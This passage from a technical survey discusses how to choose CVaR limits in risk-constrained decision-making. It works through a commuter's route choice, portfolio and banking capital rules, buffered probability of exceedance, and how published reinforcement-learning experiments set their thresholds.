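With β = 60 and α = 0.9, a driver who may choose at random gets the lowest mean that meets the constraint, 28.0 minutes, by taking route A on about 42% of days and B on the rest. The best ν is 28. One more percentage point of route A lowers the mean by 0.052 minutes and raises the CVaR by 0.24, so λ is 0.052/0.24, or about 0.217. The algorithm in the previous section switched routes at λ = 0.26, but that value applies when the driver must choose A or B outright. Each minute beyond 28 therefore counts as 1 + 10 × 0.217, or about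 3.2 minutes. Both routes then have an expected u of about 34.97, which is why the driver is willing to mix them.

| Threshold β | Best mixture | Kink ν | Price λ | Weight of a minute beyond ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 42% A, 58% B | 28 | 0.217 | 3.2 |
| 45 | 50% B, 50% C | 40 | 0.98 | 10.8 |

A driver who sets β = 45 therefore acts as if they would accept ten extra minutes on a quick day to shorten an equally likely slow day by one minute. Few drivers who choose 45 would have considered that trade, and some would refuse it.

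The average time added by each minute of CVaR reduction also jumps, from 0.217 minutes for every limit between 50 and 70 to 0.98 minutes for every limit between 40 and 50. A driver who would accept half a minute of added average time per minute of CVaR reduction should take route B every day, which requires a limit of exactly 50. At 49 the added time per minute is about twice what this driver would accept, and at 51 it is less than half.

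The average time added per minute of CVaR reduction depends on the available options as well as on β. If roadworks slow route C from 40 minutes to 45, a limit of 47 is still feasible, but reducing CVaR then adds 2.96 minutes of average time per minute of reduction, up from 0.98. Neither the driver's attitude to risk nor the threshold has changed.

The portfolio experiments by Hu and colleagues show the same effect. Their investor starts with a wealth of 1 and must keep an average of at least 0.94 in the worst 5% of outcomes. When the investor can trade away every source of risk, λ is 0.072. Adding an income risk that no asset offsets raises λ to 0.140 under the same limit. Dividing λ by the tail share of 0.05 and adding 1 gives the weight the investor puts on a dollar lost beyond the kink, which is 2.4 in the first case and 3.8 in the second.

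If the objective and the constraint use different costs, the trade-off between them has mixed units. A driver who minimises fuel under a limit on the CVaR of travel time uses extra litres of fuel for each minute by which CVaR falls, and that rate may be even harder to judge in advance.

The user could state u directly instead of β, but Rigter and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that it is difficult to shape a utility function so that it produces the desired behaviour. A user who starts from β can at least compute λ and ν afterwards and check whether the trade-off they imply is acceptable.

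### A limit that the driver meets at night and breaks in the morning

Suppose every route takes 10 minutes longer on 4% of mornings, and the driver learns of the delay from a traffic report that morning. The evening before, route C has a 0.96 probability of taking 40 minutes and a 0.04 probability of taking 50, so its CVaR at α = 0.9 is 44 and it meets a limit of 45. After a bad report, route C is certain to take 50 minutes and the CVaRs of B and A are 60 and 80, so no route meets the limit, even though the driver knew the evening before that this could happen.

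The limit can also make a gamble the recommended choice after bad news, which worsens the conflict. The two plans to compare are taking C every day, and taking C on ordinary mornings but A after a bad report.

| | C every day | C, but A after a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40.4 | 39.8 |
| CVaR, judged the evening before | 44 | 41.8 |
| CVaR after a bad report | 50 | 80 |

The evening before, the second plan is better on both counts. A 130-minute journey happens on only 0.2% of all mornings, which adds little to the CVaR, and the usual 30 minutes on route A are much quicker than 50 on C. After the bad report, the order of the two CVaRs reverses. Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, call a sequence of risk evaluations time-inconsistent when one prospect looks less risky than another at one time and more risky later. They note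 that this can happen when someone re-applies the same static measure to the remaining costs in each period.

After bad news, the driver on the second plan chooses the route with the lowest average, as someone with no aversion to risk would. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015) describes the same pattern in an earlier portfolio example, where a static risk measure makes a risk-averse investor look risk-neutral partway through.

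*Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) describes two options. The decision-maker can commit to the original plan or use a risk measure that stays consistent as information arrives. Commitment makes sense if the limit applies across all mornings. A courier firm that has promised a certain average over its worst 10% of deliveries keeps that promise by following the plan, even on mornings that look bad. Commitment makes less sense for a driver who decides afresh each day and, after a bad report, faces a route with a CVaR of 80 when the limit is 45.

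The paper takes the second course, limiting the CVaR of a system's distance from a desired set of states at every step, given what the controller knew one step earlier. For the driver, the simplest version is to apply the limit again each morning. The limit then has to be at least 50, since no lower limit can be met after a bad report. But on ordinary mornings a limit of 50 allows route B, which the driver's original limit of 45 was meant to exclude. The driver would therefore need a separate limit for each kind of morning.

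Nested CVaR, another consistent measure, first computes the CVaR for each kind of morning and then takes the CVaR of those results. For the plan with C every day it gives 44, as before. For the plan with A after a bad report it averages 80 over 4% of mornings and 40 over another 6%, which gives 56, so a limit of 45 now rules this plan out. But 56 minutes is not the average journey over any tenth of mornings, so a user who liked β as a plain statement about bad days loses that advantage. Haskell and colleagues cite work arguing that nested measures are hard to elicit, interpret and justify, and other work showing that they can be too conservative. They also cite an argument that committed plans are easier to specify and closer to what people mean by an acceptable outcome.

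### When free information does harm

The traffic report is free, and the driver can use it to choose a better route. But if the limit applies each morning, the driver may prefer not to hear the report. The table assumes that the driver chooses one route for each kind of morning.

| | β = 50 | β = 52 |
|---|---|---|
| No report | C every day: 40.4 | B every day: 30.6 |
| Report, limit on the whole plan | B, but C after a bad report: 31.0 | B, but A after a bad report: 30.4 |
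| Report, limit on each morning | B, but C after a bad report: 31.0 | B, but C after a bad report: 31.0 |

At β = 52, a limit on each morning makes the report harmful. Without the report, the driver takes route B every day, with a CVaR of 50.4. With it, B exceeds the limit after a bad report, so the driver has to switch to C, which raises the average by 0.4 minutes. A rational driver would accept up to 0.4 extra minutes a day to avoid hearing the report. At β = 50, the same report saves 9.4 minutes a day, because without it the possible delay puts B just over the limit every day.

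Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, found both effects in the maintenance of buildings and other assets. A manager who must repair an asset when its probability of failure exceeds a legal limit may pay to avoid a free inspection, and may also pay a lot for data that barely change the estimate. They explain that neither happens without such a rule, because a decision-maker can then ignore the information, so the best plan with it is at least as good as the best plan without it. A rule that depends on current beliefs removes that option. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that when decision-makers are unsure of the probabilities and judge each policy by its lowest expected value, free information can hurt them only if they must act on it.

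The dispute long predates CVaR constraints, having begun in the 1970s over chance-constrained programming, which limits the probability of a bad outcome. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which sample information had a negative value and perfect information had an even lower one. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, treated the negative value and the reversed order as separate parts of the dilemma. Jagannathan and LaValle later argued over the use of sample information in these models. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, then re-examined whether chance-constrained problems are equivalent to maximising expected utility, and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within them.

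Both parts of the dilemma carry over to CVaR if the limit applies after the information arrives and the constrained cost differs from the minimised one. Suppose a back road uses 1 litre of fuel and takes 30 minutes, or 120 on the 5% of days when it is jammed, while a motorway uses 2 litres and always takes 40. The driver minimises expected fuel use and limits the CVaR of travel time to 80 minutes at α = 0.9. The back road has a CVaR of 75, so without information the driver always takes it and uses 1 litre a day. With a perfect forecast, the driver must take the motorway on jammed days and uses 1.05 litres a day on average. With a forecast that catches only half of the jams and gives no false alarms, the average is 1.025 litres. The partial forecast therefore has a value of −0.025 litres and the perfect one −0.05, which is the same order as Blau's.

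Part of this loss arises because the driver's objective counts only fuel and leaves out the 4 minutes that the perfect forecast takes off the average journey. If the driver minimises and limits the same cost, a perfect forecast can't raise the average cost in this way, because the quickest route on a given day is also the one most likely to meet the limit. The forecast can still make the problem infeasible on days when every route is slow.

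Holding u fixed avoids the problem. A driver who computes ν and λ the evening before and keeps them the next morning minimises an ordinary expected utility, so free information can't harm them. The harm arises when the driver applies β again each morning, because this changes ν and λ, and so changes the implied trade-off between expected cost and risk.

### Limits on people who do not bear the worst losses

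So far, whoever sets the limit also bears the outcome, but banks and regulators usually limit somebody else. A trader who makes a very large loss loses a job and perhaps a reputation but does not have to cover the loss, so beyond a certain point larger losses hardly matter to the trader. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) models this with a utility function in which disutility grows more slowly than the loss. It proves that, in many standard market models, a limit on expected shortfall (CVaR) does not reduce the highest utility such a trader can attain.

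The proof uses a payoff with two values, a moderate gain that occurs almost always and an enormous loss that occurs with a tiny probability. Suppose the worst 10% of outcomes must average at least −10 and the trader wants a gain of 100. If the loss has probability 0.001, the limit allows it to be as large as 10,900. If it has probability 0.00001, the limit allows about 1.1 million. Suppose also that the trader's utility is the square root of a gain, or minus twice the square root of a loss. A certain gain of 100 has utility 10. With the largest losses allowed, the first payoff has expected utility 9.78 and the second 9.98. The trader can get as close to 10 as desired by making the loss rarer and larger, and can then do the same with a bigger gain.

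The trader also has to be able to afford the payoff. Taking on the enormous loss amounts to selling insurance against a market crash, and the income from that insurance pays for the gain. In the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, the premium per unit of probability grows without bound as the crash becomes more extreme, provided the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate.

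Among the routes with equal CVaRs, a driver whose dislike of a delay grew only as the square root of its length would prefer the one with the three-day delay. No CVaR limit at α = 0.9 that allows the 70-minute route could prevent that choice.

*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019), also by Armstrong and Brigo, attributes the failure to a property that the first section described as an advantage of CVaR, which is that doubling every cost doubles the risk. If a trader finds a portfolio that costs nothing, has a CVaR of zero or less and might make a profit, they can keep doubling it without ever reaching the limit.

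Armstrong and Brigo instead propose limiting the expected value of a penalty that grows faster than the loss. In the Black–Scholes market, such a limit binds on a trader with limited liability if the penalty is the loss raised to any power above 1. In the route family, the expected squared delay is 5M, which is 250 for the 50-minute delay, 500 for the 100-minute delay and 25,000 for the three-day delay. A limit of 1,000 would admit the first two routes and exclude the others.

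Their result depends on losses having no floor. Chen, Stadje and Zhang (2020), in *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization*, studied a firm whose wealth can't fall below zero and whose owners care only about what remains after it has paid its debts. Without a limit, the firm gambles and ends with nothing in the worst states of the market. Unless the firm is very wealthy or the limit is loose, either a VaR or an expected-shortfall limit makes default less likely, and both lead to the same portfolio. But when the firm does default, its creditors still receive nothing. Basak and Shapiro had earlier found that the shortfall limit protected better against large losses than the VaR limit for a firm that values its total assets and is averse to risk throughout. Both papers limit the discounted expected shortfall below a fixed level of wealth, rather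 than the average over a fixed share of outcomes, so their limit is not exactly a CVaR limit.

Checking the risk more often also helps, up to a point. In *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020) let a risk manager check the trader's position at every moment and estimate the loss over a short window, assuming that the position stays the same. This caps the size of the position unless the asset's Sharpe ratio, its expected excess return divided by its volatility, is very high. With a ten-day window, a 2.5% tail and low interest rates, their formula gives a cut-off of about 11.7, whereas the stock in Hu and colleagues' experiments has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. Unlike a limit on the final outcome, the cap reduces the utility the trader can attain. But if the trader can also buy and sell options, the checks no longer reduce that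 utility, because the trader can keep renewing short-lived versions of the two-value payoff that pass every check.

The planning and learning algorithms in the earlier sections minimise expected cost, so they don't choose as this trader does, but capping the cost can accidentally make them do so. Suppose a simulator stops any run that reaches 60 minutes and records its cost as 60. Route A then appears to have a mean of 22 and a CVaR of 40, so it passes a limit of 45 although its true CVaR is 70. Anything that would have happened after the first hour also has no effect on the algorithm's choice.

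### The case for a fixed limit

Many users are not free to choose how heavily to penalise risk. Hu and colleagues point out that regulators, trading desks and investment clients usually impose an explicit upper bound on losses. If an investor replaces the bound with a penalty, an arbitrary coefficient λ does not guarantee that the resulting portfolio meets the bound. A fund manager whose client accepts an average loss of at most 6% in the worst 5% of years needs a strategy that stays within that limit, whatever λ it implies. The mandate sets both α and β, and the objection that nobody chose λ is much weaker when the client has deliberately chosen the limit.

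Their results also suggest that a CVaR limit on final wealth can produce sensible behaviour along the way. Without a binding limit, the investor with no unhedgeable income risk always holds 0.40 in the stock, and final wealth averages 0.867 in the worst 5% of outcomes. With the limit at 0.94, the average holding falls to 0.298 and expected final wealth falls by only 0.8%, from 1.032 to 1.024. The size of the reduction in the holding depends on the path. On one favourable path they report, the holding returns to about 0.40 and wealth ends at 1.31, while on an unfavourable path it falls to about 0.07 and wealth ends at 0.947. A uniformly cautious investor would have given up more of the gains for the same protection.

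They also computed the CVaR of wealth at intermediate dates, using only the information available at the start. It stayed within the limit set for the final date at every date they checked. This held with and without unhedgeable income, with a penalty on rapid trading, and in a model where faster trading worsens the price the investor gets. These tests assumed an interest rate of zero and no incoming payments. They don't settle the conflict in the traffic example, which concerns the CVaR after bad news rather than before it.

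This investor becomes more careful after losses, whereas the driver with the committed plan gambled after a bad report. The kink in u explains the difference. The investor is most cautious near the kink, where a further loss counts for more than an equal gain. In the version with a penalty on rapid trading, Hu and colleagues report a kink at a wealth of about 0.947, close to where the unfavourable paths end. Far below the kink, u is straight again. Their formulas imply that an investor who had no trading costs and was certain to finish there would hold about 0.98 in the stock, 2.4 times the unconstrained amount. A sudden crash could put an investor in that position, but their model excludes crashes because it assumes that prices move smoothly.

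## Ways of setting the threshold

### Capital that has to absorb the losses

Banks can derive a CVaR limit from the capital they hold against trading losses. Under the Basel Committee's international standard, *Internal models approach*, banks that measure trading risk with their own models compute expected shortfall daily at the 97.5th percentile, so α = 0.975 and the tail is the worst 2.5% of outcomes. They start from ten-day losses and scale them up for risks that take longer to sell off, using horizons of up to 120 days.

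The standard requires capital equal to the latest expected shortfall or 1.5 times its average over the previous 60 days, whichever is larger, plus separate charges for defaults and for risks that the bank has too little data to model. It sets no cap on expected shortfall, but a bank can derive one from the capital it has set aside. With 30 million, its average expected shortfall must stay at or below 20 million, which serves as β. If the bank's daily forecasts perform badly against its actual results, the multiplier rises by up to 0.5, which can lower the limit to 15 million. Tightening the limit as the model proves less reliable is a sensible feature to copy in other fields.

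The 20 million limit applies to CVaR under stressed conditions, not under the bank's ordinary forecasts. The Basel Committee requires banks to calculate the losses their current positions would suffer in the worst 12 months of a history going back at least to 2007. A planner who used the same limit but estimated CVaR from a calm recent year would allow far more risk than the supervisors intended.

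The standard took effect internationally in January 2023, but countries adopt it at different speeds. According to the Council of the EU, the EU postponed it until 1 January 2027. The European Commission has since adopted temporary adjustments that would run for three years from that date, unless the European Parliament or the Council objected.

A bank can usually meet such a limit by selling positions, if necessary all of them. The driver has no equivalent option, because staying at home is not one of the choices. The bank's limit also reflects how much it can lose, so β rises when the bank raises more capital, even if its owners dislike losses as much as before.

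### A cost that counts as failure

Some problems have a cost c above which a failure occurs, such as the journey time beyond which a driver misses the start of a shift. Setting β = c limits how often this happens. VaR is the smallest cost in the tail and CVaR is the average cost there, so VaR can't exceed CVaR. If CVaR is at most c, VaR is too, and by the definition of VaR the cost exceeds c with probability at most 1 − α.

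The reverse does not hold. Suppose the shift starts 60 minutes after the driver leaves home, and the driver accepts being late on one day in ten. Route A is late on 5% of days, so it meets this requirement, but its CVaR of 70 exceeds 60. With β = 60 the driver has to take route B, which is never late but takes 5.2 minutes longer on average. If the driver may choose between the routes at random, the best mixture uses route A on 42% of days and is late on about 2% of all days, a fifth of the rate the driver accepts.

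Engineers accept this caution because a CVaR limit accounts for the size of both failures and near misses. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) compares a structure whose load exceeds its strength by 0.01 kilonewtons with one whose load exceeds it by 100 kilonewtons. A limit on the probability of failure treats these as equally bad and ignores near misses.

Unlike the probability of failure, CVaR also depends on how the engineer measures the excess of load over strength. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* points out that the same cases count as failures whether the test is load minus strength above 0 or load divided by strength above 1. Suppose that half of the worst 10% of cases have a load of 10 against a strength of 5, and the other half have a load of 90 against a strength of 100. The average difference is −2.5, which meets a CVaR limit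 of 0, but the average of the ratio minus 1 is 0.45, which violates the same limit. An engineer who takes β from a failure point therefore also has to choose a measure in which twice the excess means a failure twice as bad.

Setting β this way requires only c and an acceptable failure rate. It does not guarantee feasibility, since no route arrives in time for a shift that starts in 30 minutes.

### The same limit as a probability

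Buffered probability of exceedance turns the constraint around. CVaR starts from a share of outcomes and gives their average cost. Buffered probability starts from a cost x and gives the share of worst outcomes that average x. Rockafellar and Royset introduced the idea in 2010 for the design of structures, and *Buffered probability of exceedance* (Mafusalov and Uryasev, 2018) extended it to general random costs. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, give a formula for it much like the one for CVaR:

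$$\bar p_x(Z)=\min_{\gamma<x}\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-\gamma,0)]}{x-\gamma}.$$

For route A and x = 60, the best γ is 20. The expected excess over 20 is 5 minutes, and 5/(60 − 20) = 12.5%. The worst 12.5% of days on route A average 60 minutes, because two fifths of them take two hours and the rest take 20 minutes.

| Cost level x (minutes) | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20% | 12.9% | 0% |
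| 50 | 16.7% | 10% | 0% |
| 60 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 70 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A route meets a CVaR limit of x at α = 0.9 exactly when its entry is at most 10%, so the table agrees with the earlier results. The formula can give too high a value for this test when x equals the longest possible journey. For route C and x = 40 it gives 100%, although the route meets a limit of 40 at every α. Norton and colleagues mention that buffered probability has an upper and a lower version, which differ only for costs that are not continuous. The 10% test is equivalent to the CVaR limit for the lower version, which is 0 here.

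Buffered probability also shows how cautious a CVaR limit is for smooth cost distributions. The formulas that Norton and colleagues derive imply that it is e ≈ 2.7 times the ordinary probability of exceeding x if costs are exponentially distributed and x is above the mean. For Pareto distributions, which have heavier tails, the factor is 4 at shape 2 and 5.2 at shape 1.5. A CVaR limit of c at α = 0.9 therefore keeps the probability of exceeding c to at most about 3.7% for exponential costs, and 2.5% and 1.9% for the two Pareto distributions. A user with exponential costs who wants to allow a 10% probability of exceeding c would have to set the tail share, 1 − α, to 27%, and would need to know the shape of the distribution to work that out.

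Many retail investors find the probability level in CVaR opaque and prefer to name a minimum acceptable sum, according to *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (Dang and Chen, 2026). For example, a retirement saver might fear ending up with less than $100,000. Dang and Chen fix this "disaster level" and trade off the buffered probability of reaching it against expected final wealth.

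Dang and Chen prove that, for a saver who commits to a plan at the start, every efficient trade-off between mean and buffered probability corresponds to an efficient trade-off between mean and CVaR, with the same distribution of final wealth. Setting a dollar level instead of a tail share makes the saver's choice clearer, but the available outcomes are the same, and so is the indifference between frequent small disasters and rare large ones. The two approaches give different strategies when the saver has to re-solve the problem consistently at each date. With a fixed tail share, the shortfall level moves with current wealth, and earlier work had found that the resulting strategies hardly respond to wealth. With a fixed dollar level, the shortfall level moves much less. In tests with a model that Dang and Chen calibrated to 88 years of US market data, the buffered-probability strategy had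 better 5th and 95th percentiles than the CVaR strategy with the same mean, and even a better CVaR, but a noticeably lower median.

The user can also specify only a loss level x, with no tail share. Rockafellar and Uryasev do this in *Minimizing Buffered Probability of Exceedance by Progressive Hedging* by minimising the buffered probability of exceeding x. Norton and colleagues found that this has an advantage in portfolio choice, because for a fixed x the same portfolio is best under every return distribution in a class that includes the normal, logistic and Student-t. By contrast, for a fixed tail share, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR depends on which of these distributions the investor assumes.

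But an unrealistic x can reverse the user's intentions. If the driver minimises the buffered probability of exceeding 30 minutes, the method selects route A, at 50%. Routes B and C both average more than 30 minutes, so their entire distributions count as tail and their buffered probabilities are 100%. This target therefore selects the riskiest route, while minimising CVaR under an equally ambitious limit would select the safest.

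### The policy already in use

Often a policy is already in use, and β can be set to its CVaR. The solution then has the lowest expected cost achievable with a CVaR no higher than today's. The current policy meets this constraint, so the problem is feasible and the solution's expected cost can't be higher than the current policy's.

In the junction example, a driver who always takes the side road averages 38 minutes with a CVaR of 62. Setting β = 62 leads to the policy that takes the side road only after a slow start, which averages 36.4 minutes with the same CVaR. The driver saves 1.6 minutes a day on average and doesn't have to decide how much risk to accept.

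Recalculating the reference also adjusts the threshold β to new conditions. When roadworks add 10 minutes to every route, the CVaR of route B rises to 60, β rises with it, and the driver's choice stays the same.

But the driver rarely knows the current CVaR exactly, and this can break the guarantee. Suppose the driver estimates it from the last 20 trips on route B, as the average of the two longest. There is a 12% chance that none of those trips took 50 minutes, which gives an estimate of 28 minutes, and a 27% chance that exactly one did, which gives 39. Both estimates are below 40, the lowest CVaR that any route can achieve, so this method has a 39% chance of setting a limit that cannot be met. Adding a margin helps, and Chow and colleagues' convergence guarantee requires one anyway, because it assumes that some policy has a CVaR strictly below β.

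Setting β to the current policy's CVaR adopts the attitude to risk of whoever designed that policy. If they ignored the tail, β will be close to the slack point and the constraint will have little effect. If they were excessively cautious, the new policy will be too. The driver could instead ask for a CVaR 10% higher or lower than today's, but only the higher limit is sure to be feasible.

### A point between the two ends

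Someone who has computed the ends of the binding zone can place the limit between them:

$$\beta=\beta_{\min}+t\,(\beta_0-\beta_{\min}),\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

For the three routes, the limit is 40 + 30t. At t = 0 the driver gets the lowest achievable CVaR, β_min = 40. At t = 0.5 the limit is 55, and at t = 1 it has no effect. Every limit with t between 0 and 1 is feasible. If a search for β_min stops too early, the CVaR of the best policy found can safely replace β_min, because that policy achieves it.

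If roadworks add 10 minutes to every route, the range becomes 50 to 80, and t = 0.5 selects the same policy as before. Changing the units from minutes to hours doesn't affect the choice either. This makes t convenient for an experimenter who wants comparable limits across several tasks.

However, it does not measure an attitude to risk. If route C slows to 45 minutes, the limit at t = 0.1 rises from 43 to 47.5 minutes, but the increase in expected cost for each minute of CVaR removed still triples, as it did with a fixed limit.

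The upper end can also change when a new policy becomes available, even if that policy is not chosen. Suppose a fourth route opens that takes 15 minutes with probability 0.95 and 213 minutes otherwise. It averages 24.9 minutes, a tenth of a minute less than route A, so it becomes the policy with the lowest expected cost. Its CVaR at α = 0.9 is 114, so β_0 rises from 70 to 114. The limit at t = 0.5 then rises from 55 to 77, and a driver who must pick one route switches from B to the riskier A. A user who relies on t should check whether another policy has nearly the same mean as the one with the lowest expected cost but a much lower CVaR, and if so, use that policy's CVaR as the upper end.

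### Choosing from the trade-off curve

The user can also solve the problem for many limits and choose one after comparing the results. The table shows these results for the three routes, with and without random mixtures.

| Limit β | Mean, one route only | Mean, mixtures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 45 | 40 | 35.1 |
| 50 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| 55 | 30.2 | 29.1 |
| 60 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| 65 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
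| 70 | 25 | 25 |

The bend at 50 is obvious here. Lowering the limit by a minute adds about 13 seconds to the average time above 50, but almost a minute below it. A driver who planned on a limit of 45 might well change it after seeing this. The main advantage of the method is that the user sees this trade-off before committing to β, whereas the earlier methods reveal it afterwards or never.

With a learning algorithm, the curve should show the CVaR that each policy achieves in fresh runs, because this can differ a lot from the limit. Tangri and Calliess varied the permitted share of bad runs on their frozen-lake task, training 500 policies from different starting points. The policies exceeded the cost limit only a quarter to half as often as the setting allowed. Reading the curve against the settings would therefore overstate how much the mean cost must rise to reduce risk. The user should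 also drop any point if another has both a lower mean and a lower CVaR.

People who find it easier to set a cost budget than a CVaR threshold can fix the budget and minimise CVaR instead. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* suggests this for a rocket engine, where the designer fixes the manufacturing budget and looks for the safest engine within it. A driver who accepts an average of at most 32 minutes and must choose one route gets route B, whose CVaR of 50 can then serve as β. Any budget of at least 25 minutes, the lowest possible average, is feasible, and this minimum is much easier to compute than β_min. The budget caps the extra average time the driver accepts for safety at 7 minutes, but doesn't specify how much extra time each minute of CVaR reduction is worth.

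### One policy for many limits

Solving the problem separately for each limit is slow if each solution takes days of training. A constraint-conditioned policy takes the limit as an additional input, so one network can cover a range of limits and the user can choose one at deployment. Constraint-conditioned policy optimisation, a method from 2023, trains a policy at a few limits and then adapts it to others without further training. Its original experiments limited expected cost rather than CVaR.

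The augmented MDP suggests how to train one policy for all CVaR thresholds. Its state includes the remaining allowance, which starts at ν, so one value function covers every ν. The confidence level and the multiplier enter only through the ratio λ/(1 − α), the penalty per unit of overdraft. A policy that takes the state, the allowance and this ratio as inputs therefore covers all combinations of α and β, given a large enough network and good enough training. Godbout and Durand's objection to training one policy for all levels of caution applies to policies that track the tail share, not to those that track the allowance.

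The flexibility has two drawbacks. If a user enters an infeasible limit, the network still chooses actions, and its output doesn't show that the limit can't be met. The user also has to check every setting they may want to use. By the general bound given earlier, the driver needs about 60,000 trips to be 95% sure that the CVaR of one policy is at most 5 minutes above its estimate. For the same assurance about ten settings at once, the driver needs about 106,000 trips for each, or over a million in total.

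### Paying to relax the limit

Resilient constrained learning, also from 2023, lets the algorithm raise a limit that is too strict. The user supplies β together with a price h(u) for relaxing it by u, and the algorithm minimises

$$V^\theta(x^0)+h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathcal{J}^\theta(x^0)\big)\le\beta+u,\quad u\ge0.$$

The relaxed problem has a solution if u can be large enough. Suppose the driver sets a threshold of 30 minutes, which no route can meet, and a penalty of 0.02u² minutes.

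| Route | Relaxation u | Price | Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| B | 20 | 8 | 30.2 | 38.2 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 40 | 42 |

The algorithm chooses route B and reports a relaxed limit of 50. With a penalty of 0.05u² it would choose C, and with 0.002u² it would choose A. The driver now has to choose h instead of β, and there is little reason to think a driver who could not name the right limit would know the right penalty for exceeding it.

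The method can also relax a limit that could have been met. With β = 45 and a penalty of 0.02u², route B costs 30.2 + 0.5 = 30.7 and route C costs 40, so the algorithm raises the limit to 50 even though route C satisfies 45. This is reasonable if 45 was only the driver's preference, but unacceptable if a contract or regulator set it.

The original experiments relaxed limits on average losses. With CVaR there is a further problem, because policy searches can get stuck. The section before last described a search with a limit of 50 that stays at route A while λ grows without bound. With a penalty of 0.02u² for relaxing the limit by u, λ would stop at 0.8, the limit would settle at 70, and the algorithm would report route A as the solution. The total, including the penalty, would be 33, which is worse than the 30.2 of route B, which needs no relaxation. Without the penalty, the driver could at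 least have seen from the growing λ that something was wrong.

When no small change to the policy can satisfy the constraints, Canary, a method developed by Tangri and Calliess, stops trying to raise the reward. It first lowers the mean cost until that is within the limit, then reduces a bound on the tail cost that combines the mean and standard deviation. The user does not have to set a penalty for exceeding the limit, but if the limit can never be met, the resulting policy is optimised only for safety.

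### Inferring the limit from choices

If an expert's decisions seem sensible, one could try to infer the CVaR limit from them. Suppose a careful driver takes route B every day. If the driver uses one route at a time and α = 0.9, the limit must be at least 50, or B would not qualify, and below 70, or the driver would have taken A. Watching the same driver during the roadworks narrows the range. If they stay on route B, whose CVaR is now 60, the limit is between 60 and 70. If they switch to C, it is between 50 and 60.

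All of this assumes that α is known. At α = 0.8, the same choice of route B before the roadworks implies a limit between 39 and 45, because the CVaRs of A, B and C are then 45, 39 and 40. At α = 0.95, it implies a limit between 50 and 120. One driver's choices in one situation are therefore weak evidence about both α and the limit, and they may come from habit or from not knowing about route A.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which learns constraints from demonstrations, mostly tries to infer which states or actions the expert avoids, usually with a limit on expected cost. This would help a user who does not know what the cost D should be. A user who knows D and lacks only β can estimate the CVaR of the expert's runs directly. This CVaR is the strictest limit the expert meets, so any limit the expert was keeping to must be at least as high. Setting β to this value is feasible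 in the same sense as setting it to the CVaR of any policy in use, with the same risk of error from small samples.

### How published experiments chose their limits

Few of the experiments described so far used any of these methods explicitly.

| Experiment | Limit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, buying goods | CVaR at most 3 (α = 0.95) | None |
| Chow and colleagues, advertisements | Worst users average at least 0.12 discounted clicks | None |
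| Tangri and Calliess, three simulated tasks | Costs of 150, 100 and 5.5 (worst 2%) | "Feasible settings" |
| Hu and colleagues, portfolio | Average final wealth of at least 0.94 in the worst 5% | The limit represents an outside mandate |

Tangri and Calliess at least made feasibility a criterion, calling a setting feasible if some policy satisfies Canary's own constraint, which is stricter than a CVaR limit. But on the battery and navigation tasks, all 30 policies that Canary trained violated this constraint on average over the second half of training, although most of them kept bad runs below 2%. The experiments therefore don't show that these two settings are feasible in this sense. If the battery setting is infeasible, that would also help explain why Canary earned so little reward on that task, since Canary would have spent its updates reducing risk.

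The three limits bind. The unconstrained method exceeded them in 69%, 51% and 31% of runs, against a permitted 2%, so its CVaR must be above the limit on every task. A reader can't tell how far the limits are from the lowest achievable CVaR.

The portfolio limit is easier to place. With an interest rate of zero, an investor who never trades keeps a wealth of 1, and without a binding limit the worst 5% of outcomes average 0.867. The limit of 0.94 is therefore 45% of the way from not trading to the unconstrained strategy. For the buyer of goods, the lowest CVaR that any of the algorithms reached was 2.000. The limit of 3 is 41% of the way from there to the CVaR of the unconstrained policy-gradient method, but 75% of the way to that of the unconstrained actor-critic method. The same β therefore restricted the policy-gradient method more than the actor-critic method, which makes their mean costs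 hard to compare.

Dang and Chen avoid this difficulty by comparing the tails of strategies that have the same mean final wealth. Doing the same for learning algorithms would require training each method several times, with different limits, until the means match.

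## Ways of doing without a threshold: a penalty weight, or lowest CVaR first

A user who can't set a limit on CVaR can instead state how much expected cost a unit of CVaR is worth and accept the tail risk that results. Alternatively, they can find the lowest CVaR that any policy achieves, then minimise the expected cost among the policies that achieve it. Neither method requires β or can be infeasible.

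### A weight on CVaR

The weighted objective is

$$\min_\theta\; V^\theta(x^0)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathcal{J}^\theta(x^0)\big).$$

Here λ is the multiplier from the Lagrangian, but the user fixes it instead of an algorithm adjusting it. A driver with λ = 0.5 would accept up to half a minute more on the average journey to take one minute off the average of the worst 10% of days. Route B has the lowest total for this driver, at 30.2 + 25 = 55.2. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh argued that users find a bound more natural than a trade-off, but many drivers could probably say how much longer an average journey they would accept to shorten the worst ones.

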